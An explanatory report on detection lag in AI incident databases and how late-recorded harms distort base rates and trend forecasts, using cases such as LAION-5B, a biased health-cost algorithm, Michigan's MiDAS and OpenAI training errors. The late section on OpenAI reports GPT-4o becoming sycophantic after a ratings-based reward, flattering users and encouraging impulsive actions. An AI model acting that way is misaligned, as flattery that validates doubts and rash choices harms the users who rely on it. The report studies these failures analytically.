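# Detection lag in AI harms and its effect on forecasting

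## Why AI harms enter the record late

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist or a hiring tool rejecting qualified people because of their names. Researchers and forecasters learn of most incidents from public databases, where a case can appear months or years after the harm began. Detection lag is the part of that delay between the first harm and the moment someone recognises it and connects it with an AI system. Forecasts of AI harm usually start from a count of past incidents, and that count leaves out incidents that are still unnoticed, unpublished or unfiled.

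On 31 October 2022, the Kansas television station KWCH reported the arrest of a Kechi police lieutenant who had used an automatic licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, did not add the story until September 2026. For almost four years, any count of 2022 incidents based on the database omitted this case.

### Five dates

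The Kechi story was public all along, so most of the delay came after the news broke. Other harms can go unnoticed for years, then reach a database within days of being noticed. Five dates are enough to distinguish these cases. The table lists them in chronological order, with an extra row for the day the case enters the database.

| Date | What it marks | Invented example | Time since the row above |
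|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The decision or flaw that later causes the harm | March 2021: a firm collects skewed data for a hiring tool | – |
| Onset | Someone or something first comes to harm | January 2023: the tool wrongly rejects its first applicant | 22 months |
| Discovery | Anyone first recognises the harm and its link to an AI system | June 2024: an auditor finds the pattern | 17 months (the detection lag) |
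| Disclosure | The harm becomes publicly known | September 2024: a newspaper prints the audit | 3 months |
| Entry | The database adds the case | February 2025 | 5 months |
| Record date | The date under which the database lists the case | September 2024, because the newspaper gave no date for the first rejection | A label, not a step |

In this example, the harm entered the database 25 months after it began, and the date listed there is 20 months too late.

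To discover an AI harm, someone must notice both the harm and the AI system's role in it. On 1 October 2024, a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in the Oerlikon district of Zürich. The harm was immediately obvious, but the attack could not be recognized as an AI incident until someone other than the attacker learned that he had used ChatGPT to plan it. The later indictment describes this use, and the AI Incident Database listed the case in September 2026.

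The record date causes the most trouble because its meaning varies from case to case. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to use the date of the harmful event, or the date when harm first occurred in a longer episode. Only editors who cannot establish either date may use a lawsuit's filing date, the date of the first public report or, as a last resort, an article's publication date. Under that rule the Kechi case belongs to 2022, so the 2022 total grew in 2026. But Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that databases typically record AI incidents by report date, which is days to months after the event. McGregor is an author of both works, so they probably differ more because the sources don't always let editors follow the rule than because the authors disagree.

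Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and found a reported start of harm for 4,276 of them, a little under half. For the others, they had to use the record date. Among incidents with both dates, the record date came a median of 117 days after the harm began.

The European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that it defines none of them. The "end" could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering from it. The start can also be impossible to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons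 for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, could not say when the faulty components entered the process.

### Where the public record comes from

Research on AI incidents often uses three databases, all of which depend heavily on the news. Contributors to the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, submit mainly news articles. Entries in the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) read like news summaries, according to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to pick incidents out of a feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day.

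The way a database collects incidents affects the dates it records. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public" (quoted in Sidhu et al.), so it doesn't count a harm that nobody has disclosed. AIM gathers articles for four days after an event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a lawsuit two years after a harm may look like a new incident. The AI Incident Database relies on a few people instead. It credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of its total. How quickly it adds an old story depends a good deal on what he and a small group of volunteers have time to read.

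Companies rarely report their own AI incidents to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the US securities filings of the firms that built or used the system involved, and found that the firms had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

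### Late, never recorded, not yet occurred

A low count of AI harms can mean that harms have happened but are not yet recorded, that they will never be recorded, or that they have not happened yet although their cause already exists. A forecaster who treats these cases alike will correct for the wrong thing.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a database as a series of filters. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must survive and reach a person who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and fit its definition of an incident. Delay at any filter makes a harm enter the database late, and some harms never get through, however long one waits. The paper's example of a harm that never gets through is a credit-scoring model in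 a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No claimant has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern. In Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), Atherton says that global reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people who experience AI harms.

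Suppose that 100 AI harms begin in 2025 and that a database lists 60 of them by the end of 2026. It will add another 15 over the following years and never list the other 25. A forecaster who waits will therefore eventually count 75 of the 100 harms. Suppose also that ten other systems have a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone. These systems don't belong in the 2025 count, and any harm they do cause will count toward a later year.

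Nobody can tell the 15 from the 25 using the database alone, because both are missing from it. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as how long earlier cases took to enter the database, or a separate search that finds harms the database missed. The same applies to the backlog of harms that have begun but that nobody has yet discovered, since some will surface and others will not.

The AI Incident Database files some reports as "AI issues", which Atherton and McGregor define as an alleged harm or near harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". This definition combines future risks with undetected past harms, which the forecaster is trying to count. The OECD's term "AI hazard" is clearer because it covers only harm that has not happened, defining a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Paeth and colleagues expected to bring the database's definition of issues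 into line with the OECD's definition of hazards, but the October 2026 edition of the guide still has the older definition.

### Censoring and truncation

Statisticians have names for two ways in which data can end too early, and the distinction matters a great deal for incident databases.

Right censoring means that the analyst is following a known case, but the event of interest has not happened by the time the data end. For example, suppose a drug went on sale in January 2023 and carries no safety warning in December 2026. An analyst who studies how long warnings take can record this drug as "almost four years, no warning yet". The entry is informative, but it leaves open whether a warning will ever come, because most of the drugs in such a list may turn out to be safe.

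Right truncation means that the case is absent from the data because its detection delay is longer than the time since the harm began. Suppose a medical chatbot began giving some patients wrong doses in March 2026, and by December nobody has connected the cases. No database lists the incident, so an analyst studying detection delays does not know it exists and cannot record its delay as "more than nine months."

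Incident databases are truncated, meaning they contain only harms that have already been detected. The delays on record therefore look shorter than the real ones, especially for recent harms. Censored data also include cases where no harm has been detected yet, which moves the estimated delay toward its true value. Much of drug safety research uses censored data, since regulators list every approved drug, including those with no known problem. AI researchers could do the same. For example, a hospital that lists every AI tool it uses and checks each one for a first incident has censored data, while a news archive of AI incidents at the same hospital is truncated because it omits tools with no reported incident.

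### Base rates and trends

One of the two main ways forecasters use past counts is to estimate a base rate, which is how often an event happens per unit of exposure. They start from this rate, then consider the particulars of the case. Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, conversations held or years in service. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as "the opportunity for harm to occur".

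A case study of people in the US who sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm shows how accounting for exposure can change the interpretation of incident counts. The study found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. It then used company figures and surveys to estimate that such conversations actually rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds, but the rate of harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the study's own uncertainty calculation put the probability that use rose while the rate fell at only 59%. Still, a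 forecaster with only the incident counts could not have seen that the rate might be falling.

A base rate should count harms by when they began, because the harms and the exposure must cover the same period. For example, a chatbot might harm ten people in 2024, when it handles 1 million conversations, and nobody in 2026, when it handles 10 million. If newspapers report all ten cases in 2026, counting by the date of the news gives a rate of zero for 2024 and one per million conversations for 2026, instead of the true rates of ten per million and zero.

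Trend extrapolation assumes that a past trend will continue, so if incidents have doubled each year, the forecaster expects them to double again. Sidhu and colleagues note that this is established practice in epidemiology, aviation and cybersecurity but still new in AI. Dating harms by when they made the news distorts the trend, because a burst of attention to old harms looks like a burst of new ones. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the Kechi case and, within days, a second case of a US police officer who had used the same company's licence-plate system to track a woman. A chart by date of entry would show a cluster of this kind of stalking in that month. But one of the two cases dates from 2022, and the cluster may only reflect an editor's search for similar stories.

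The same doubt applies to the headline figures. Booth reported that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Atherton told him that the rise came partly from closer media scrutiny. An OECD paper from February 2026, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, makes a more modest claim, tracking how the share of coverage shifts among 14 themes. That is a sound use of news data, but it measures media attention. The people who build these collections advise against relying on them alone to estimate rates of harm. Atherton and McGregor warn that their database is not a "comprehensive denominator for risk rates", and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a similar collection for AI agents, lists prevalence estimates among the uses that its data do not support.

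Counting harms by when they began only partly solves the problem, because the most recent months will always show too few until their reports come in. A forecaster also needs to decide when a harm began if its cause lies in a dataset from years earlier, and to estimate how long AI incidents take to reach the record and how much the delay distorts counts and growth rates. Drug safety and cybersecurity have dealt with late discovery for longer, so it is useful to ask what their experience can supply where AI data are thin. The forecaster then needs to estimate how much to add to last year's count for reports still to come, and what base rate to use if many harms are never recorded. When a count rises, the forecaster needs to work out whether harm is increasing or people are searching for it more. The forecast also needs to be worded so that people can agree two years later on whether it was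 right, even if late cases are still arriving.

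## Dating harms that begin in data collection or training

Some AI harms originate before anyone uses the system. A developer may collect bad data, or reward a model for the wrong thing during training, months or years before anyone is harmed. These harms have several plausible start dates, and the choice of date can change the year in which a harm is counted.

### Rules for assigning the dates

Before looking for a date, it helps to write down who is harmed and how, because one flaw can cause several kinds of harm, each with its own onset.

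Developers seldom publish the date a flaw entered the data or the system. But a flaw has to exist before it can hurt anyone, so its origin can't be later than the onset of harm. Sometimes, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, no evidence narrows the origin date further, and "unknown" is then the right entry.

If a system can hurt people only once it is in use, the harm began no earlier than the system's release and no later than when the first documented victim was hurt.

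Discovery means recognising the harm. A suspicion that something might be wrong is not enough, but a technical explanation is not required. Someone who recognises that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice has discovered the harm, even if engineers need another six months to find the fault in its training. A court filing can count as disclosure even if few people read it.

Often the evidence gives only an interval for a date. The detection lag is then an interval too:

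- shortest lag = earliest possible discovery − latest possible onset (or zero, if that is negative)
- longest lag = latest possible discovery − earliest possible onset

Suppose a harm began between 1 October 2023 and 31 March 2024, and an auditor found it between 1 June and 31 August 2024. The lag is at least two months (31 March to 1 June) and at most eleven (1 October to 31 August). Recording only the midpoint, six and a half months, would hide that range. Yearly counts are also uncertain, because about half of the onset interval lies in 2023 and half in 2024. A forecaster with no reason to favour any day can count half a harm in each year, or make two counts, one with every onset as early as possible and one with every onset as late as possible. If both counts lead to the same forecast, the uncertainty about dates doesn't matter.

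### Abuse images in LAION-5B

On 31 March 2022 LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned links to images on the public web. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) warned that the dataset was uncurated and described a filter for illegal content, but the filter missed some. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory paper, reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION announced on 19 December 2023 that it was taking its datasets offline (LAION, 2023).

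The flaw entered the dataset when LAION gathered the links, so it originated no later than the dataset's release in March 2022. LAION (2024) says the dataset draws on web data up to September 2022, but that cannot be right given the March release, so the dated release post is better evidence.

The onset depends on the harm. One harm is the further spread of images of real children, and LAION began spreading links to those images the day it released the dataset. Another is the creation of new abuse images by models trained on the dataset. Nobody can date the first such image, or say which images a model could not have made without the illegal material. According to the Stanford study, quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, the material probably influences what a model produces, but its presence does not show that the influence is drastic. The two harms need separate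 entries, and only the spread of the links has a usable onset.

techyes' *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) puts the start of Stanford's search in September 2023. Discovery therefore falls between 1 September and 19 December, and the lag is between 17 and 21 months. LAION complained that Stanford had known for "many weeks or even months" before the report, which would favour the shorter end. But LAION had a grievance, because it had learned of the report from the press, so the full interval is safer.

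Three earlier events do not count as the discovery of abuse images in LAION's datasets. 404 Media found public chats from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed that their datasets might pick up such images, but that was a suspicion. In 2022 Google decided against releasing its image generator Imagen after an audit of a LAION dataset, but the findings quoted by Fortune (2023) are pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes, which are different harms. By March 2023 LAION had computed hashes, short codes that identify a file, for the images in LAION-5B to protect the dataset against tampering. In 2024 it compared those hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and found matches. LAION thus had the hashes it needed for the discovery about nine months before the news broke, but had not yet compared them with the lists.

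The size of the harm is also less certain than its date. Stanford counted 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. LAION removed 2,236 links and called that number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for images already on the child-protection organisations' lists, since the check would have missed any others.

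### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. In October 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed that one widely used algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for illness. At the same level of health, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients with scores just high enough for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

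The harm originated in the developer's choice of cost as the training target, but the date of that choice is unpublished. The study covers patients from 2013 to 2015, so the harm had begun by 2013, perhaps years earlier. The researchers probably found the pattern between 2016, after the data ended, and October 2019, when the study was published. On those dates, the lag from onset to discovery was at least two years, with no known upper limit. The delay from onset to publication was at least five years and nine months.

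If a harm has existed since "at least 2013," the data should keep the "at least." A forecaster who enters 2013 as the onset treats the shortest possible delay as the actual delay, so the average delay over several such cases will be too low.

The study identified the product only as "a widely used algorithm". Government Technology reported that New York regulators named it as UnitedHealth's Impact Pro in a letter dated 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared. If the name had come out a year later, a database organised by product would have needed separate disclosure dates for the harm and the product's identity.

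### Michigan's fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused people of unemployment fraud from October 2013. It was an automated decision system, and the accounts of it don't suggest that it learned from data. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* summarises a lawsuit alleging that MiDAS looked for discrepancies in people's files and penalised them automatically. A forecast that counts only machine learning would exclude MiDAS, but the case shows how a fault in the data can do harm for years.

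According to Government Technology, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that MiDAS often accused people without the information it needed because of a fault in importing data. If the fault was there from the start, it dates from October 2013 at the latest.

The onset of harm in the MiDAS case could be any of several days, depending on what counts as harm. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how MiDAS sent people a questionnaire through an online mailbox they had little reason to check, and gave them 10 days to answer. They then received a letter charging them with fraud, and had another 30 days to appeal before the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Someone who counts a false accusation as harm will date the onset at least 30 days earlier than someone who counts only lost money. Either definition works if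 the forecaster applies it to every case.

Dating the harm by the benefit claim, however, would be wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that the state also ran MiDAS on claims going back another six years, so this method would place some harms in 2007, years before the system existed.

Discovery is the hardest event to date here. The people falsely accused knew at once that the accusation was wrong, but each saw only one case and may have blamed a clerk. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) confirms that the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015. The records show that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year earlier, since the evidence was on file, but they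 leave open whether anyone understood it. Discovery can safely be placed between October 2013 and August 2015, so the lag is under two years. Lawyers had made the matter public by 2015, when they sued.

The count kept growing after that. A state review released in December 2016 found at least 20,000 false accusations, according to Courthouse News. According to a University of Michigan explainer (2024), the number was about 40,000, and the victims waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement. A forecaster who stopped updating the case after the 2016 review would count only about half the victims.

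### A training error at OpenAI, and one that surfaced in days

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The habit was harmless, so it has no onset of harm in the strict sense, but OpenAI documented it well enough to show how a training error spreads. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first clear sighting to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, though it adds that the habit may have started earlier. Staff did not find it alarming. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, they looked again and traced it to a reward that was meant to train an optional "Nerdy" personality and that favoured answers mentioning creatures.

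OpenAI withdrew that personality in March 2026 and published its explanation on 29 April. The cause therefore became known roughly three to six months after the symptom. Under the rule above, the discovery date is November, because staff had by then seen the behaviour and knew which system produced it. The later date still matters for forecasting repairs, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and learned the same behaviour.

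In April 2025 the same company caught a more serious training fault within days. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

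Even this onset date is slightly uncertain, because OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before the launch and some of them may have received harmful flattery before 24 April. The three-day lag also applies only to the model's behaviour. If a user made a bad decision that weekend because ChatGPT had encouraged it, the link to the update could have taken much longer to find, or never have been found.

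| Case | Origin | Onset | Discovery | Disclosure | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B: spread of links to abuse images | By March 2022 | 31 March 2022 | 1 September to 19 December 2023 | 19 December 2023 | 17 to 21 months |
| Health-risk algorithm | Unknown, by 2013 | By 2013 | 2016 to October 2019 | October 2019 | At least 2 years |
| MiDAS (automated decisions, not machine learning) | Probably by October 2013 | October 2013 | October 2013 to August 2015 | By 2015 | Under 2 years |
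| Creature words in OpenAI's models (no real harm) | By November 2025 | By November 2025 | November 2025; cause by April 2026 | Cause: 29 April 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Before 24 April 2025 | 24 April 2025, or slightly earlier | 27 April 2025 | By 2 May 2025 | About 3 days |

### Why one fault took days and others took years

Visibility can explain at most part of the difference in how quickly these harms were detected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users, each of whom could read the flattery on the screen, while the patients in the health study never saw how their scores compared with anyone else's. But the people accused by MiDAS saw their accusations, and the system still ran for almost two years. The first users of the sycophantic model also saw its answers and liked them.

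Many of these people had nothing to compare the system's behavior with. ChatGPT's users had talked to the previous version the week before, so they could notice a change. The health algorithm had been biased throughout the period studied, and the usual check could not reveal this because its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. UnitedHealth replied to the study that its model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but was also why the bias was so hard to see. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten such algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the health records of almost 50,000 patients to compare the scores with actual illness.

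A before-and-after comparison can also mislead. Fraud findings in Michigan rose sharply as soon as MiDAS started, but a fraud agency would hope to see that from a new system. I expect harms that look like success in the operator's own figures to stay hidden longer than most, though one case is weak evidence for that.

When the LAION dataset was released, Beaumont argued that its openness would let people find dangers that go unnoticed in closed datasets. This happened, but it took at least 17 months because the search required more than access to the dataset. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how the team matched image fingerprints against databases of known abuse images, which few researchers can consult. A developer could run the same check on a closed dataset, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether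 it had.

Victims' complaints were of limited help in detecting these harms. The children in the LAION images could hardly have known that a list of billions of links included them. MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, but many didn't learn of the accusation in time to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 inadequate, so people could not appeal on time. When people did appeal, the fraud finding held up in only 8% of cases. Taken together, those appeals were strong evidence of a systematic fault.

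People could also trace the sycophancy episode to a single update on a known date, which OpenAI could undo in about a day. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the ratings looked good. The harm therefore reached the public first, even though almost every condition favoured early discovery.

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, since GPT-4o met nearly all of them at once. A forecaster can still ask which conditions a new system lacks. For example, a new hiring tool whose rejected applicants never learn their scores, and whose vendor allows no outside tests, looks much more like the health algorithm than like ChatGPT, so a first year without reported harm is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

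### One dataset, many models

A single flawed dataset can lead to dozens of harms that begin at different times. Suppose that four image generators are trained on a dataset from 2021, that they first hurt someone in 2022, 2023, 2023 and 2025, and that a newspaper reveals all four cases in 2026. For a base rate, each harm counts in the year of its onset, even though all four share an origin and a disclosure date.

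The four harms are not independent, though, because the developer might have prevented all of them by cleaning the dataset. A forecaster should record the common origin next to each onset and treat the group as one piece of evidence when estimating how often developers release flawed datasets. Counting the harms separately would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

The links between datasets and models are often missing. Fortune noted that it is not always clear which image generators derive from LAION's data. A flaw can also persist in models after the dataset is withdrawn. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that the company Runway had only recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face, some eight months after Stanford recommended withdrawing such models. The removal did not affect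 copies that people had already downloaded. At OpenAI, the goblin habit spread through training on the models' own answers, so GPT-5.5 had it without ever having had the "Nerdy" personality.

Incident databases tend not to record where a harm began. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by the problem closest to the harm. They recorded malicious use in 198, problematic data collection or use in 86 and poor training data in 25. Under this method, a sexual deepfake counts as malicious use even when the tool behind it runs on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION's data. The 25 cases are therefore a poor guide to how often harm starts in a dataset.

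Forecasters also need to decide what counts as one incident. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that a single entry in the AI Incident Database may cover one harm or a series of harms that a journalist combined into one story. MiDAS could count as anything from one incident to 40,000. The right count is 40,000 accusations for a rate per claim and one for a rate per government system.

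### Harms with no first day

Some harms build up too gradually to have a start date. Li and colleagues mention the loss of critical thinking and the devaluation of human artists as examples, and Hoffmann adds the effects of AI companions on relationships. Both expect incident databases to miss such harms because the databases collect individual events.

A forecaster who still wants an onset date has to choose a threshold. Imagine a tutoring app whose users fall behind similar pupils by one more point each school term. The harm begins in the third term if the threshold is three points and in the fifth if it is five. Because the same data can give either date, the forecaster has to write down the threshold before anyone looks at the data. The threshold should also reflect how large a harm has to be to matter. If it is the smallest gap that a study can detect, the harm will seem to have begun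 earlier in a larger study.

Often it is better not to assign an onset date. Forecasters can instead track the gap, in points per term, and forecast its size at a given date. They should then leave the harm out of the incident count, because counting a slow decline among millions of pupils as one incident would mean very little.

### Cases chosen because someone found them

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed and documented well enough to date. These cases show that a lag can be three days or more than two years, but because of right truncation, they can't show how long the longest lags are.

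The table would look much the same whether or not discovery is getting faster. Its two oldest cases date from 2013 and its two newest from 2025, but the 2025 cases are necessarily ones that were found quickly, since any fault from that year that takes five years to find is missing from the table.

Companies also bias the record by choosing what to disclose. Li and colleagues suspect that the record understates problems in data collection and development, partly because companies have little reason to publish what they find in their own products, and often no duty to. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the goblin error, which was amusing and harmless. A company that traced a real injury to the same kind of error would have to consider its legal exposure before disclosing it.

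## How long AI incidents take to reach public records

Two studies from 2026 measured delays across whole databases instead of a handful of well-documented cases. They measured the time from the harm to a public report, or to the date under which a database lists the incident. Neither measured detection lag, because incident records rarely include the day someone first recognised the harm.

| Incidents | Interval | Result |
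|---|---|---|
| 4,276 incidents of all kinds from three databases (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Start of harm to record date | Median 117 days; middle half between 5 and 485 days |
| 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, 2014 to 2025 (Abraham and colleagues) | Incident date to report date | Mean 170 days |
| Deepfake incidents after 2021 (Abraham and colleagues) | Incident date to report date | Median 1 day; mean 17 days; 97.7% within four months |

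The median lag was 117 days, but a quarter of the incidents had a record date within five days of the start of the harm, and another quarter had one about 16 months or more after it.

### What the record date means

Allmendinger and colleagues took each record date from the database that supplied the incident, but the three databases define that date differently. The AI Incident Database gives its editors' best estimate of when the harm occurred. AIAAIC gives only the month or year of the occurrence, so the researchers narrowed it where they could, using the earliest news report from that period. The OECD's AIM, which supplied about two thirds of the incidents, gives the date a news article appeared.

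Suppose a harm begins on 1 March 2025, a newspaper reports it on 1 September, and the AI Incident Database adds it the following February. In AIM, the record date is 184 days after the harm began. In the AI Incident Database, the gap between the harm and its recorded date is zero if an editor finds the March date, and 184 days if the editor has to use the article's date. Neither figure includes the five months between the article and the database entry. Careful dating therefore shortens the measured gap even though the public learned of the harm no sooner. Forecasters also can't use the 117 days to estimate how long an incident takes to appear in the AI Incident Database.

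The researchers' dating method also affects the measured delay. If a source gave only the year in which a harm began, they used 1 January. A harm that began on 1 September 2024 and made the news four days later would then have a recorded delay of 248 days. Late coverage can also inflate the figure, because the researchers only looked for duplicates among news records within 45 days of each other. A much later story about the same harm could remain as a separate incident with a long delay.

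Other choices make delays look shorter. Some sources say only that a harm had been happening "since at least" a certain date, and the researchers used that date as the start. Slow cases from recent years are also missing. The net effect is unclear. The coding scheme marks which start dates are imprecise and which are only the latest possible dates, so a forecaster can recalculate the median without those cases.

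### The missing start dates

The other 4,725 incidents have no reported start date. Because they make up more than half of the 9,001, the median delay for the full set could be anywhere from zero, if they all made the news on the day they began, to many years, if they all went unnoticed for that long. About 1,070 of the dated incidents took longer than 485 days to make the news. Depending on the undated ones, the share of all incidents that took that long could be anywhere from 12% to 64%.

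The true figures are probably less extreme, but the undated incidents may well differ from the dated ones. A crash usually has a known date, while a biased scoring tool often has no known first victim and can run for years. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem with disinformation campaigns, where journalists may merge separate acts into one story and leave out the details of each. If the undated half is mostly such cases, 117 days is too low. But short news items about recent scams may also omit the date, and if many of the undated incidents are of that kind, 117 days is too high.

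Start dates are also missing unevenly. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 54% had a start date, compared with 46% of the rest.

When an incident's date is missing, using the record date instead sets the delay to zero and can reverse the order of events. When the researchers dated every incident by its record date as a test, 106 more incidents appeared to have happened after the company had warned investors of that type of risk, although the harm had begun before the warning. Their main conclusions still held, but those of a study of delays would not, because the missing dates are what such a study is meant to measure.

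### Three averages for the same vehicles

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a curve to the delays for autonomous vehicles. They chose a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, because it fitted better than the two alternatives they tried. The mean of the logarithms, μ, was 2.84, and their standard deviation, σ, was 2.59, with delays in days. These two numbers give the median and mean of the curve:

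- median = e^μ = e^2.84 ≈ 17 days
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^6.19 ≈ 490 days

A forecaster could therefore describe the typical delay for these vehicles as 17 days, 170 days (the observed mean) or 490 days.

The median and the mean differ because a few very slow cases raise the mean but barely affect the median. For example, ten invented delays of 0, 1, 2, 5, 9, 20, 45, 120, 400 and 1,500 days have a median of 14.5 days and a mean of 210. Without the slowest case, the median falls to 9 days and the mean to 67.

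The fitted mean of 490 days is higher still because the curve extends past the longest delay in the data. Fewer than 4% of delays on the curve exceed five years, but they contribute almost four fifths of the mean. The researchers had excluded delays of more than five years as invalid. Ending the curve at five years as well lowers its mean to about 110 days.

The curve is only a rough guide even below five years. It puts 82% of delays under six months, but the researchers report that 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. They chose six months as the period needing correction because of the 95% figure.

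On the fitted curve, 59% of incidents are public within 30 days, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year. A single figure, such as "the delay is 170 days", can mislead a forecaster into assuming that nearly all of last month's incidents are still missing and that all of last year's are public.

Those percentages are points on the delay distribution, F(u), which is the share of eventually recorded harms that reach the record within time u of onset. A forecaster needs several such points because counts of incidents from last month and from two years ago are incomplete to different degrees.

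### Why a one-day median needs checking

Deepfakes may well become public faster than most AI harms. A forged video causes harm when people see it, so the person it imitates can complain on the day it appears. The case of the biased health algorithm took at least five years and nine months to go from onset to publication. Vehicle incidents can take longer to become public than one would expect of crashes, because some of them aren't crashes. One of the 75 cases concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which is harder to date than a collision.

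But a median of one day can also result from how editors date incidents. If nobody knows when a fake first circulated, Atherton and McGregor allow the editor to use the date of the first public report, which makes the recorded delay zero. If 60 of 100 deepfakes were dated this way, the median delay for all 100 would be zero days, even if the other 40 took a median of two months to surface.

Incidents that take years to become public may also be missing from the data. A company that loses money to a cloned voice has reasons to keep quiet, and the public may first hear of the fraud at a trial years later, if at all. Delays of several years were common for deepfake incidents from before 2019, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to people discovering them in retrospect. Part of the drop to one day occurs because the data end in September 2025, too early for a deepfake from 2024 to show a delay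 of several years. Journalists may also now find deepfakes much faster.

One day is therefore a reasonable figure for deepfakes that quickly become news, and a poor one for those that stay private at first.

### Faster sources and what they miss

News-based databases can be slow, as the Kechi case showed. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) write in *Scheming in the wild* that adding a report to a database can take days, weeks or months. MIT's *incident timeline* charts reports from the AI Incident Database after a language model has classified them, so it has the database's delays and cannot serve as an independent check on them.

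Mandatory reporting can be much faster. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days or face penalties. The reports include minor collisions that few newspapers would print. Abraham and colleagues analysed 793 of these reports, compared with 75 vehicle incidents from all locations in the AI Incident Database. However, the California reports cover only one technology in one state.

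Reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act are due within 2 to 15 days, but they shorten the public's wait only if the authorities publish them.

A reporting deadline also has no effect until someone notices the harm. A company can report a collision within ten days because someone usually notices it at once.

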